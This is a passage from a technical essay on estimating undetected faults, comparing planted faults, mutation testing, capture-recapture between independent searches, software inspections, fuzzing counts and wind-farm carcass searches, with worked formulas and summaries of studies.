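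In the Pascal experiment, which planted one error in each of 408 program copies, a planted error occasionally corrected a real one. Planting only one fault per copy keeps planted faults from interfering with one another, but a planted fault can still interfere with the real ones in its copy.

Real faults also interfere with each other. Dunham and Lauterbach ran more than 13 million test cases, about 12 million of them to investigate interaction, and found faults that interacted. A related NASA report, also called *An experiment in software reliability*, suggests that interaction may be one reason software reliability sometimes decays. Repairing one fault could, for instance, expose another that it had been hiding.

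Interaction between faults makes it hard even to count them. The NASA team first counted 20 faults in one program and later reduced this to 17, because three of the repairs were for faults that did not exist. In one case, the programmer had applied two repairs together and the failure had gone away, but rerunning the tests showed that only one of the repairs was needed.

Adding a known failure to a log of past behaviour avoids most of this, since it can't alter the system that produced the log. The added failure can still affect the search, for example by taking up a reviewer's time.

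### What would narrow the ratio?

If a search finds a share p of the planted cases and the detectability ratio is d, it misses a fraction 1 − d × p of the real cases. The table gives this fraction for two searches, and the total number of real cases there would be if the first search had found 40 of them.

| Detectability ratio | Miss fraction, search finds 80% of planted cases | Real cases if that search found 40 | Miss fraction, search finds 90% of planted cases |
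|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 12% | 45 | 1% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 50 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 63 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 250 | 82% |

If a search finds real faults at half the rate of planted ones (a ratio of 0.5), raising its score on planted faults from 80% to 90% lowers the fraction of real faults it misses by only 5 percentage points. Lowering the ratio from 1.0 to 0.5 raises that fraction by at least 40 points at either score. If the ratio is known only to be between 0.5 and 0.8, the report on a search that finds 80% of planted faults should give a miss fraction between 36% and 60%.

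In principle, a tester can estimate the ratio from the search itself by comparing how quickly the planted and real faults run out. Yip and colleagues tried this in simulations with 100 planted faults and 400 real ones that failed half as often. When the search stopped after finding 70% of the planted faults, 28% of the simulations gave no estimate. In the rest, the estimated number of real faults had a standard deviation of 114, compared with 44 when the ratio was known. The method also assumes that all the real faults fail at the same rate. If some are much harder to find than the rest, the tester will find the easy ones, then few others, and conclude that few faults are left. Yip and colleagues advise getting the ratio from outside sources or making the planted faults as much like real ones as possible.

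Real faults discovered by other means are a good outside source for estimating the ratio between the detection rates of real and planted faults. A company can take an old version of a program, list the faults that customers reported after its release, and run the search on that version to see what share of them it finds. Dividing that share by the share of planted faults found gives an estimate of the ratio. The operator of an AI system could do the same with failures that users reported. The estimate is probably still too high, because it covers only faults that somebody eventually noticed. Controlled experiments that compare planted faults with known real ones have the same limitation.

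A more direct check is to re-examine a random sample of what the search passed over. In an example from Schwarz, researchers tagged 1,510 fish on their way to spawn. Survey teams later examined 45,595 carcasses and saw 279 tags. A second team rechecked 8,462 of the carcasses recorded as untagged and found 6 tags the first teams had overlooked. At that rate, the first teams had seen about 90% of the tags on the carcasses they examined, so tagged fish had seemed harder to find than they were. Correcting for this lowered the estimated population from about 247,000 to 221,000. The standard error rose from about 13,300 to 15,000 because the correction depended on just 6 tags.

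## How closely do planted faults match real ones in software?

If researchers already know the real faults in a program, they can measure the detectability ratio directly. They plant more faults, run the same tests on both kinds, and compare the share of each kind that the tests find. Such programs are rare because someone must first have found each real fault, reproduced it and worked out how to repair it. Several groups have made the comparison since the 1980s, and the results depend heavily on the method used to make the planted faults.

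### Seventeen programs for one task

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested the assumptions behind fault seeding. They took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written independently to do the same job and made 408 faulty versions of them, each with one planted fault.

They measured difficulty by mean time to failure, the average amount of running before a program fails. A fault that affects one run in 100 has a mean time to failure of 100 runs, and a tester who tries varied inputs will probably find it within a few hundred. A fault that affects one run in 10,000 may remain undetected after months of testing.

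The experiment tested the assumptions that planted and real faults are about equally hard to find, that all faults of one type are equally hard to find, and that faults don't interfere with each other.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports that simple planting methods could produce faults of any difficulty, from obvious to nearly invisible, and that the real faults in the programs varied just as widely. The paper presents both results as support for the assumption that planted faults resemble real ones.

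That support is weaker than it sounds, because two groups of faults can both range from easy to hard and still contain different proportions of easy ones. That difference is enough to bias the estimate.

The other two assumptions failed. Faults of the same type were not equally hard to find, and a planted fault occasionally corrected a real one. Each copy had only one planted fault, so the experiment could not show how often planted faults interfere with each other. Planting 20 faults in one program creates 190 pairs that could interfere.

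Knight and Ammann still thought the method could be made useful by changing its underlying model to allow for these results. This seems reasonable, because the basic proportion only needs planted and real faults to match in average difficulty. Planting can produce faults of any difficulty, so a tester could in principle choose a set that matches the real ones, but would have to know how difficult the real ones are.

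### Small changes with large effects

*A Semantic Model of Program Faults* (Offutt and Hayes, 1995) proposes a way to define a realistic planted fault. It distinguishes a fault's syntactic size, which is how much of the program's text must change to repair it, from its semantic size, which is the share of possible inputs for which it causes a wrong answer.

A fault's size in the code can be very different from the size of its effect on the program's results. Suppose a loop should add one to every number in a list, and somebody types a minus sign instead of a plus. Only one character is wrong, but nearly every run of the program will fail. Typing "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to" is just as small a slip, but it matters only when two values are equal. A programmer who calculates the mean of a list instead of the median has written quite different code, yet for many lists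 the two answers agree.

People who plant faults tend to choose syntactically small ones, which are easier to define and track, but detection in testing depends on semantic size. Offutt and Hayes therefore suggested calling a set of planted faults realistic if their semantic sizes are distributed roughly like those of real faults. Researchers can estimate these sizes by running many test cases, preferably with inputs that reflect how people use the program, and counting how many expose each fault.

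Offutt and Hayes gave figures for 55 faults that Offutt and a colleague had planted by hand in C++ programs, copying mistakes that C++ programmers commonly make. Between 80% and 100% of the test cases exposed each of the 15 easiest faults, between 20% and 52% exposed each of another 14, and between 0.9% and 10% exposed each of the other 26. Although all 55 imitated common mistakes, some were about 100 times easier to trigger than others. Offutt and Hayes thought the 15 easiest were close to useless for experiments, though they admitted this was only intuition. They also had little data on the semantic sizes of real faults, so they could not check whether their set was realistic.

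### Mutation testing asks a different question

Most researchers now plant faults by *mutation* rather than by hand. A tool makes small changes to the program by following fixed rules called mutation operators. Typical operators replace a constant, swap one arithmetic or comparison operator for another, reverse the condition of an "if" statement, or delete a statement. Each altered copy is a *mutant*, and a test "kills" it by exposing the change. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that a set of tests kills.

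A tool can produce thousands of mutants from a program, and other researchers can reproduce them exactly. But mutation testing is only used to judge whether a set of tests is good enough, not to estimate how many faults are left. When the tests miss a mutant, the tester writes a better test.

Two hypotheses justify the use of such small changes. The *competent-programmer hypothesis* is that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct, so real faults should be small departures from a correct program. Offutt and Hayes point out that "close" could refer to the program's text or to its behaviour, and researchers have described the hypothesis in both ways.

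The *coupling hypothesis* is that tests which detect all the simple faults in a program will also detect most of the complex ones. Offutt found support for it by running tests designed for single changes on mutants with two changes. Those complex faults were still combinations of artificial ones, so the experiment did not show whether real faults behave the same way.

Even if both hypotheses are true, they don't provide a detection rate for real faults. The coupling hypothesis describes tests that kill every simple mutant, so it doesn't imply that tests that kill 75% of the mutants will find 75% of the real faults.

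Offutt and Hayes also note that fault seeding and mutation testing need different faults. Fault seeding needs planted faults that are as easy to find as real ones. For mutation testing, harder faults may be better, because finding them requires stronger tests. A researcher who improves a mutation tool by making its mutants harder to find could therefore make them less suitable for estimating how many faults remain.

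Some mutants can't be detected because the change has no effect on what the program does. Researchers call these *equivalent mutants*, and no program can identify all of them. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 mutants, 100 of them equivalent, and the tests detect 720. The mutation score is 72%, but the tests have detected 80% of the 900 mutants that can be detected. If the tests also find 40 real faults, the estimated total number of real faults is about 56 (40 / 0.72) when equivalent mutants are counted and 50 (40 / 0.80) when they are excluded.

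### A test on 38 real faults

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with both real and hand-planted faults. The real faults came from Space, a 5,905-line program developed at the European Space Agency. It had 38 known faults, found during testing and use or in later research. The hand-planted faults came from the Siemens suite of seven small programs. Ten people had planted them, trying to make them as realistic as possible.

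For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of 100 test cases from a large pool. They ran each set on the faulty versions and on the mutants (for Space, on a tenth of the mutants, because there were more than 11,000). If no test in the pool killed a mutant, they treated it as equivalent and left it out. The table gives the average share of the known faults and of the mutants that a set of tests found, and the last column is the detectability ratio of the known faults to the mutants.

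| Program | Source of the known faults | Mutants found | Known faults found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Real | 75% | 77% | 1.03 |
| Printtokens2 | Planted by hand | 99% | 93% | 0.94 |
| Totinfo | Planted by hand | 99% | 89% | 0.90 |
| Tcas | Planted by hand | 90% | 79% | 0.88 |
| Replace | Planted by hand | 93% | 67% | 0.72 |
| Schedule | Planted by hand | 96% | 66% | 0.69 |
| Schedule2 | Planted by hand | 96% | 63% | 0.66 |
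| Printtokens | Planted by hand | 97% | 63% | 0.65 |

In the program Space, the mutants were almost exactly as easy to find as the real faults. In the other seven programs, the hand-planted faults were harder to find than the mutants, often much harder. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the mutants resembled real faults but the hand-planted faults did not.

This conclusion comes from comparing different programs, because no program in the study had both real and hand-planted faults. On average, a single test case exposed 14% of the real faults in Space, but only 3.5% of the hand-planted faults in the Siemens programs. Stronger tests don't explain the difference, because the tests for Space were no better at killing mutants, and in most of the comparisons they were worse. But Space was more than ten times as long as any of the other programs, and the researchers could not separate the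 effect of size from other factors.

The hand-planted faults in the Siemens suite were hard to detect at least partly because the researchers who built it had removed the easy ones. They tried out their faults before publishing them and discarded about 38% because too many test cases exposed them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. The difficulty of the remaining faults therefore doesn't show that people naturally plant faults that are too hard.

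The choice of planted faults would matter a good deal to someone estimating a total. Suppose the real faults in Replace were as easy to find as its mutants, as real faults were in Space. A tester who planted the hand-written faults would find 67% of them and 93% of the real ones, and would overestimate the number of real faults by 39%.

The comparison for Space also leaves out the faults that are hardest to detect, both planted and real. The researchers dropped every mutant that the test pool could not kill, and all 38 real faults had already been found. The match therefore has not been shown to hold for real faults that no one has found.

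### A test on 357 real faults

Nine years later, Just, Jalali and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They used about 230,000 mutants and five open-source Java programs totalling 321,000 lines of code.

The researchers collected the real faults from the programs' records of past repairs. Of 1,179 changes that looked like repairs, they could compile the old and new versions for 836 and reproduce the fault with a test for 437. They also wanted each repair without unrelated changes that the programmer had made at the same time, which left 357 faults. Someone had noticed, repaired and written a test for each of these faults.

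For each fault, the researchers built pairs of test suites that differed only by one test that exposed the fault. If adding that test also killed at least one more mutant, they counted the fault as coupled to the mutants. By this standard, 262 of the 357 faults (73%) were coupled.

Much of the coupling came from tests that ran code no earlier test had run. Adding such a test killed more mutants 94% of the time, and 28 more on average. Adding a test that ran no new code killed more mutants only 59% of the time, and two more on average.

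The mutants did not represent the other 95 faults. For 25 of these, a stronger version of an existing operator would have helped. In one of them, the program looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last. Another 7 faults needed a new kind of operator. For the remaining 63, about 17% of all the faults, the researchers could see no suitable operator.

In 37 of those 63 cases, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm and had to change or rewrite it. In seven others, the fault was excess code, which the programmer deleted. The rest included calls to the wrong one of two similar methods, misused libraries and errors in numerical calculation. One program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and checking whether the result was zero. This test fails when both numbers are extremely small, because the computer rounds their product to zero.

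The 73% figure means that a test that exposes one of these faults usually kills an extra mutant too. It is not a detection rate, because a different test might kill the same mutant and miss the fault.

Just and colleagues also asked whether tests that kill more mutants find more real faults. They used three tools to generate 35,141 test suites and found a positive correlation, usually moderate or strong. For 182 of the 194 faults they could analyse, the suites that found the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than the suites that missed it, even when they counted only mutants in code that both suites ran.

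The correlation covers only 194 of the 357 faults, because a comparison needs some suites that find the fault and some that don't. For another 159, no generated suite found the fault. These faults matter most to someone estimating what a search has missed, and the correlation provides no evidence about them.

### Larger test suites find more of everything

The generated suites also varied widely in size. One version of the tool EvoSuite produced 21 tests per suite on average, while another tool, Randoop, produced nearly 7,000. A suite with thousands of tests will probably kill more mutants and find more real faults than a suite with 20. Mutation scores and real fault detection would then rise together across the collection, even if mutation scores were a poor guide to which of two equally large suites was better.

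Just and colleagues controlled for how much code the test suites ran, but not for the number of tests. In 2018, Mike Papadakis and colleagues found that the correlation between mutation scores and real-fault detection became weak once they controlled for the number of tests.

The choice of mutation tool also matters. Just and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Namin and Kakarla repeated the work on Space with another tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation score and detection of real faults. The program and its real faults were the same, so a favourable result for one set of mutants may not hold for another.

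Real and artificial faults can also differ in how they cause failures. A fault may corrupt a value inside a program without affecting the output, for example because a later step overwrites the value. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) found that this almost never happened with real faults in unit tests, which test one small part of a program at a time, but was much more common with mutants. Real faults stayed hidden this way substantially more often in tests of whole programs than in unit tests. A detectability ratio measured with unit tests may therefore be wrong for tests of the complete system.

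### Imitating the faults on record

Mutants miss some kinds of fault, so an alternative is to copy faults that have occurred in practice. Engineers who do *fault injection* have worked on this for decades. They put faults into a running system to test how well the rest of it keeps working, and they want those faults to resemble the ones users encounter.

Christmansson and Chillarege (1996), in *Generation of an Error Set that Emulates Software Faults*, considered saving the time spent waiting for injected faults to take effect by instead injecting "errors", the corrupted states that faults would produce. The engineer must then know which states real faults produce and check that the injected errors resemble the results of software faults, not hardware faults. Natella, Winter and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, still considered it unclear whether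 commonly injected errors, such as flipped bits and random values, represented real software faults.

Injecting a corrupted state directly has a further disadvantage for estimating missed faults. How likely a fault is to be detected depends partly on how often it corrupts the program's state. Direct injection corrupts the state every time, so the injected cases could be much easier to find than the faults they represent.

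More recent tools learn from examples of real faults or ordinary code. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* compared four tools on the real faults in Defects4J, the collection that grew out of the work of Just and colleagues. One was an ordinary mutation tool, another used handwritten patterns, a third used machine learning, and the fourth, µBERT, used CodeBERT, a language model trained on program code. Planted faults that looked like real ones didn't necessarily behave like them. This agrees with Offutt and Hayes, who in 1995 distinguished the size of a change from the size of its effect.

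CodeBERT is far smaller than current language models, so the result does not show how well a current model could imitate real faults. A current model can rewrite a whole function, and might produce some of the wrong algorithms that mutation operators can't. But it learns about faults largely from those that people have noticed and described, which may be easier to find than the rest. To judge its faults, researchers would need to compare how many tests expose them with how many tests expose real faults, not just ask programmers whether they look realistic.

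*Fuzzers* search for crashes by running a program on huge numbers of random or partly random inputs. Comparing them raises the same problem, because researchers need programs with known bugs, and real bugs are hard to collect in large numbers. One solution is to generate programs from scratch. The researcher starts with a block of code that crashes when it runs, then surrounds it with branches and loops that make it harder to reach. This gives precise control over the number of bugs and how hard they are to reach, but the generated programs may not resemble real ones.

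Planted bugs can make a fuzzer look better at finding real bugs than it is. Suppose a planted crash occurs only when four bytes of the input equal a particular number. A fuzzer that guesses at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the crash on each attempt, while one that reads the number from the program's code will succeed almost at once. If all the planted bugs are of this kind, the second fuzzer may find them all but could still miss most real bugs, such as those that depend on an unusual sequence of valid inputs.

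### Ranking tools and counting faults

Researchers mostly use artificial faults to decide which of two testing methods is better, which only requires that the methods rank in the same order on planted and real faults. Suppose three test suites find 60%, 75% and 90% of the planted faults, and 30%, 37.5% and 45% of the real ones. The ranking is the same and the correlation is perfect, but someone using the planted faults to estimate how many real faults the best suite misses would report 10% when the true figure is 55%.

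The work by Just and colleagues on 357 real faults is evidence about ranking test suites. They did not remove equivalent mutants, and they say that they do not interpret absolute mutation scores. Their correlations are compatible with almost any detectability ratio, including 0.5.

The results for Space do compare absolute rates, and on average they give an accurate estimate. A typical set of tests found 29 of the 38 real faults and 75% of the mutants, which gives an estimate of 39. But a tester has only one set of tests, and individual sets varied. Every set found between 65% and 82% of the mutants, so the set that found the fewest real faults (20) would have given an estimate between 24 and 31, and the set that found the most (37) would have given one between 45 and 57. Some of this variation is chance error from having only 38 real faults, but it would affect anyone who tried to estimate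 their number.

*Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria* (Andrews, Briand and colleagues, 2006) repeated the comparison on Space with tests chosen to cover particular parts of the code. Detection of the mutants again predicted detection of the real faults well, but the researchers warned that the result would probably vary between environments. For instance, if programmers review their code carefully before testing, they will already have removed the easy faults, and ordinary mutants will be too easy to detect to represent the rest.

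Their remedy is to keep only the harder-to-detect mutants when the remaining real faults are likely to be hard to detect. How many to keep depends on how hard the real faults are to detect in that environment. Other researchers had made a similar selection among the real faults in Space. They wanted to study a program that had already been through a fair amount of testing, so they kept only the 11 faults, of the 33 then available, that fewer than 1.5% of the tests exposed. The mutants that match all 38 faults on average would probably be easier to detect than those 11.

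## Can two independent searches replace planted faults?

Planted faults are useful because somebody already knows they are there, and the same is true of real faults that another person has found. In Hyman's alternative to Mills's method, two people search separately, and the share of the first person's faults that the second also finds shows how well the second person searches. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture, which means estimating the size of a population from the overlap between two or more searches.

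Let the first searcher find n₁ faults and the second find n₂, with m faults on both lists. With the first searcher's list in place of the planted faults, the usual proportion gives

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

For example, suppose the first searcher finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second searcher found half of the first one's faults, so the 30 faults should be half of the total, which is then 60. Together they found 50 different faults, so about 10 are left.

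Both searches can be automated. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) ran a keyword search and a search by meaning over a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. The keyword search flagged 49 markets, the search by meaning flagged 56, and 30 were flagged by both. With Chapman's correction, the estimated total is about 91, with a 95% interval of 78 to 104. Together the searches flagged 75 different markets, so they probably missed about 16.

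The marked faults are real, so nobody has to imitate unseen faults or remove leftover planted ones afterwards. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites John Musa and colleagues, who argued that planting gives inaccurate estimates because planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones.

To replace planted faults, the two searches must be independent. The second search must be equally likely to find a fault whether or not the first search found it. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) specifies that this must hold across the population as a whole. Keeping the searchers apart stops them from copying each other, but it doesn't ensure independence, because both may still find the same faults easy to spot.

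The lists also have to be accurate. Two inspectors may describe the same defect differently or notice it in different places, and somebody has to recognise the match. If that person missed 5 of the 20 matches in the example above, the estimate would rise from 60 to 80. False positives usually raise it too, because they lengthen the lists but seldom appear on both.

### Shared difficulty and different search areas

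Suppose the searchers work separately but agree about which faults are easy. Fault i has detection probability pᵢ for each of them, and the average over all N faults is p̄. Each searcher finds about N × p̄ faults. A fault is on both lists with probability pᵢ², so the overlap is about N times the average of the squares. That average is larger than p̄² by the variance of the detection probabilities, σ², so the formula gives

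(N × p̄)² / [N × (p̄² + σ²)] = N / (1 + CV²),

where CV = σ/p̄ is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a fraction of the average. Schwarz's formula for easy and hard fish is the special case with two groups.

If a program has 100 faults, and each searcher has a 90% chance of finding each fault in the easy half and a 10% chance of finding each fault in the hard half, the average chance of finding a fault is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4. CV² is therefore 0.64, and the estimated total is 100/1.64, or 61 faults. The searchers find 59 different faults between them, so they conclude that 2 remain, but the actual number is 41.

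The opposite error occurs when the searchers look in different places. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* describes two such debuggers as "fishing in different waters". If the half of the faults that is easy for one searcher is hard for the other, each still finds 50 faults, but they have only 9 in common and the estimate is 278.

| Which faults the two searchers find easy | Found by both | Estimated total | Different faults found | Estimated left | Actually left |
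|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones | 41 | 61 | 59 | 2 | 41 |
| Unrelated ones | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Opposite ones | 9 | 278 | 91 | 187 | 9 |

All three cases fit one formula. If r is the correlation, across faults, between the two searchers' detection probabilities, the estimate tends to

N / (1 + r × CV₁ × CV₂).

So only one of the two searches has to be equally likely to find every fault. If CV₂ is zero, the bias disappears, however uneven the first search is. Examining a random sample very thoroughly comes close to this, because every fault has the same chance of being in the sample, but the examiner still has to recognise the hard faults in it.

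In practice, the estimate is probably too low more often than too high. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) recounts how Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web in 1998 from the overlap between six search engines. They warned that their figure was a lower bound, because search engines tend to find the same pages. In 2004, Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data, allowed for some pages being harder to find than others, and got a figure about 2.5 times as large.

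Automatic classifiers can also miss the same items. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared programs that detect AI-written text. Two detectors from the same developer, Pangram, tended to miss the same AI-written pages, with a correlation between their misses of 0.43 on one benchmark and 0.56 on another. Their misses overlapped far less with those of Binoculars-Falcon, another developer's detector. If two detectors each found half the AI-written pages and their misses had a correlation of 0.43, the overlap formula would give only 70% of the true number of AI-written pages.

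With a third search, one can check for some of this dependence and correct for it, by seeing whether the first two searchers agree more often than chance would explain among the faults the third found. Three searches produce eight combinations of found and missed, but faults missed by all three are never observed, so estimating their number still requires an assumption that can't be tested with the data. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, explains that the usual models for several lists allow some lists to depend on each other but assume that no interaction involves all of them at once.

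### How well overlap works in software inspections

In a software inspection, several people separately read a document or code to look for defects. Researchers have tested capture-recapture on inspections more than anywhere else in software, because each inspection produces several lists drawn from the same set of defects.

Briand and colleagues used data from two experiments with software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Six to eight people had read each of eight requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. The documents contained 15 to 29 known defects. These were real defects from the writing of the documents or later stages of development, and the experimenters had put them back. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two to six readers and compared each team's estimate with the known total.

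With two inspectors, the three steadiest estimators had median errors of −36%, −45% and −52%. With three inspectors, their median errors were between −28% and −34%. Other estimators were closer on average but occasionally far off, and one estimate from a team of three was 15 times the true number. The researchers considered a median error above 20% too large for practical use, so they advised against using these methods with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, models that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Also allowing for differences between inspectors did not clearly improve the estimates, perhaps because these inspectors were all experienced.

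They recommended the *jackknife* estimator, which uses the number of defects that only one inspector found. If many defects are on just one list, there are probably others on none. In its simplest form, for k inspectors who find D different defects, f₁ of them on one list only, the estimate is

D + f₁ × (k − 1)/k.

If four inspectors find 20 defects, and 8 of those were each found by only one inspector, the formula gives an estimated total of 26. With two inspectors, the estimate can never be more than one and a half times the number found, so it will always be too low if they find less than two thirds of the defects. This helps to explain the −52%.

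Although the error is usually in the same direction, multiplying every estimate by a single correction factor from past inspections can't work well, because the size of the bias differs so much between documents. For the jackknife with two inspectors, the factor would be about two. Briand and colleagues tried this and found that it nearly quadrupled the variance of the estimates. Estimates that had been far too low were still too low, while those that had been slightly low were now too high.

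El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, looked more closely at pairs of inspectors, because many organisations can't spare four people. They simulated 48 combinations of inspector ability and defect difficulty, with 30 defects per document and 1,000 inspections per combination. In two of these combinations, both inspectors were equally good, and each was nine times as likely to find an easy defect as a hard one. Chapman's estimate was typically 27% too low when a third of the defects were hard, and 53% too low when two thirds were. The formula N/(1 + CV²) predicts shortfalls of 26% and 51%.

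Differences between inspectors did much less harm. When all the defects were easy and one inspector was three times as good as the other, Chapman's estimate was only 7% too low. Chapman's formula always gives a number, even when the lists share no defects, but that number can be useless. In some of the simulations with only hard defects, the typical estimate was 3 when the true total was 30.

El-Emam and Laitenberger nevertheless recommend Chapman's estimator to pairs who only need to decide whether to inspect a document again. Suppose an organisation wants each inspection to find at least 57% of the defects, the average in a review of published results. If a pair finds 20 of 30 defects, an estimate of 24 makes the inspection look 83% effective when it was 67%, but either figure is high enough to stop. In most of the simulations, the estimates led to better decisions than the common practice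 of never inspecting again. But the decisions were often right less than 70% of the time, and some were right only because an inaccurate estimate happened to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

These tests all used defects whose number somebody knew or had chosen. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, instead used requirements documents from a university project course, with the defects that occurred naturally in them. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. The direction of the error can therefore change as the search continues, which makes a simple correction even less promising. Walia and Carver still found the estimates useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

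Researchers also disagree about the best estimator. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors on the Software* favours "sample coverage" estimators over the jackknife and finds that they need the fewest inspectors for accurate results. These estimators start from the found defects' share of the total detection probability.

### Removing, recapturing or planting

Two unbiased methods can differ greatly in precision, so bias is only part of the comparison. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, compared three ways of running a test. In a *removal* test, the tester repairs each fault when it first causes a failure, and the estimate depends on how quickly new faults stop appearing. In a *recapture* test, the tester also repairs the fault but leaves a counter in its place to record each time it would have caused another failure. In the third design, the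 tester plants faults before running either kind of test. A recapture test doesn't require a second searcher, because the recaptures are repeat encounters with the same fault in one long test.

The table gives the theoretical standard errors for a program with 400 real faults.

| Real faults found | Removal, none planted | Removal, 200 planted | Recapture, none planted | Recapture, 200 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
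| 18% | 737 | 73 | 137 | 67 |
| 45% | 128 | 37 | 42 | 31 |
| 63% | 54 | 25 | 24 | 20 |
| 80% | 23 | 15 | 13 | 12 |

Planting helps most when the search has found little. After a short removal test with no planted faults, the estimate is practically worthless, and more than half of the simulations of such tests gave no finite estimate. A removal test can barely distinguish a program with many hard-to-find faults from one with a few obvious ones. Planted faults distinguish these cases by directly showing how fast the test finds faults, and recaptured faults do the same.

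To get the extra precision, the tester spends time on failures from faults that are already known. Lloyd and colleagues therefore compared the designs again, assuming that every failure takes the same effort. By that measure, planting gains nothing once the test has found about two thirds of the real faults, and simple removal is then better than recapture. They point out that different assumptions about effort could change this result. For example, if the counters record repeat failures automatically, recapture may take almost no effort.

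Lloyd and colleagues also assume that every fault, planted or real, is equally easy to find. Their results therefore show which design has the least random error when no design is biased.

### Counting how often each fault appears

A fuzzer may trigger the same fault thousands of times, and counting how often each fault appears helps estimate what it has missed. Ecologists use similar counts to estimate how many species they have not seen, and Marcel Böhme brought their methods to software testing in 2018. If a fuzzer has run n inputs and f₁ faults have appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will reveal a new fault is f₁/n. Anne Chao's related estimate of the number of undiscovered faults is about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of faults that have appeared exactly twice. After a million inputs, with 6 faults seen once and 3 seen twice, the chance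 of a new fault on the next input is about 6 in a million, and about 6 faults are undiscovered. *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, a letter in a medical statistics journal, explains that Chao's estimate is unbiased in large samples if all cases are equally easy to find. When they aren't, it tends to be too low. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't require equal difficulty, and it is closer to what someone counting failures wants because it measures how often undiscovered faults would cause them. But it only applies to inputs like those in the test and to failures that the fuzzer can recognise. Both estimates may miss faults that produce a wrong answer without a crash.

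### When to plant and when to compare searches

Comparing two searches works best when there are plenty of real faults and the searches find them in quite different ways. Two readers with the same training and checklist are a poor choice, and so are two classifiers from one developer. The ideal second search is a careful examination of a random sample, if the sample is large enough to contain a useful number of faults.

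Planting is better when real faults are rare. If a program has 5 faults and two searchers each find 2 of them, there is a 30% chance that they find none in common, even if all the faults are equally easy to find. Planting also lets a tester check for a dangerous kind of fault that has not yet occurred, if somebody can construct a convincing example.

Combining planted faults with two searches can reveal problems that neither method would reveal alone. Suppose two searchers each find 50 of 100 planted faults, with 40 in common. If their searches were independent, they would have only about 25 in common. The overlap formula therefore estimates 62.5 planted faults instead of 100. If the real faults have the same pattern of shared difficulty, the overlap estimate for them should also be multiplied by 1.6. This correction still requires the planted faults to be as hard for each searcher to find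 as the real ones, but it also requires the two searchers' finds to overlap to the same degree for both kinds of fault.

The two methods may also disagree about a single searcher, who might find 90% of the planted faults but only 60% of the real faults on a colleague's list. Shared difficulty can't explain the gap, because it would make the 60% an overestimate. The planted faults are probably too easy to find, and the detectability ratio is about 0.67 or lower. But the colleague may have searched different parts of the program, reported false positives, or described the same faults in ways that nobody matched, so these explanations should be checked first.

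If a searcher finds 60% of the planted faults and 90% of the faults on the colleague's list, the planted faults may be harder to find than the real ones, or the colleague may have found only the easy real ones. Real faults from another source, such as later user reports, would help decide between these explanations. If both figures are 90%, the planted faults are about as easy to find as those on the colleague's list, but the real faults that both people missed could be much harder to find.

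## What have other fields learned from planting known cases?

Mills's testers searched a program that stayed the same until someone changed it, but an AI incident-detection pipeline monitors a stream of events, and a failure it misses may leave nothing to find later. People who count dead birds at wind farms, look for planets in telescope data or screen bags at airports face the same difficulty, and all three fields have planted known cases for years. They have also learned what happens when the planted cases differ from the real ones.

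### Dead birds at wind farms

Wind turbines kill birds and bats, and some permits require the operator to estimate how many. Searchers walk the ground around the turbines at regular intervals and count carcasses. Hallingstad, Riser-Espinoza and colleagues (2023), in *Game bird carcasses are less persistent than raptor carcasses*, list the ways in which a carcass can escape the count. The searchers may overlook it, a scavenger may take it before they arrive, or it may fall where nobody searches. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each of these gives the chance that a carcass is counted, so

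deaths = carcasses found / (p × r × a).

Here p is the chance that a searcher finds a carcass that is still there, r is the chance that the carcass lasts until the next search, and a is the share of carcasses that land on searched ground. If searchers find 12 carcasses, and p, r and a are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8, the estimate is 12/(0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8), or about 43 deaths.

Planting supplies the first two values. To measure p, a colleague sets out carcasses just before a search and counts how many the searchers find. To measure r, somebody leaves carcasses in the field and checks repeatedly to see when they disappear. The third value comes from a map. *Estimating Bat and Bird Mortality Occurring at Wind Energy Turbines* divided the ground into rings 10 metres wide and combined the share of each ring that was searched with the share of dead bats that land in it. Searching the half of the ground nearest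 the tower may cover well over half the carcasses.

Animals die throughout the interval between searches, so r is an average. If S(t) is the chance that a carcass is still there t days after death, and searches are T days apart, then

r = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt.

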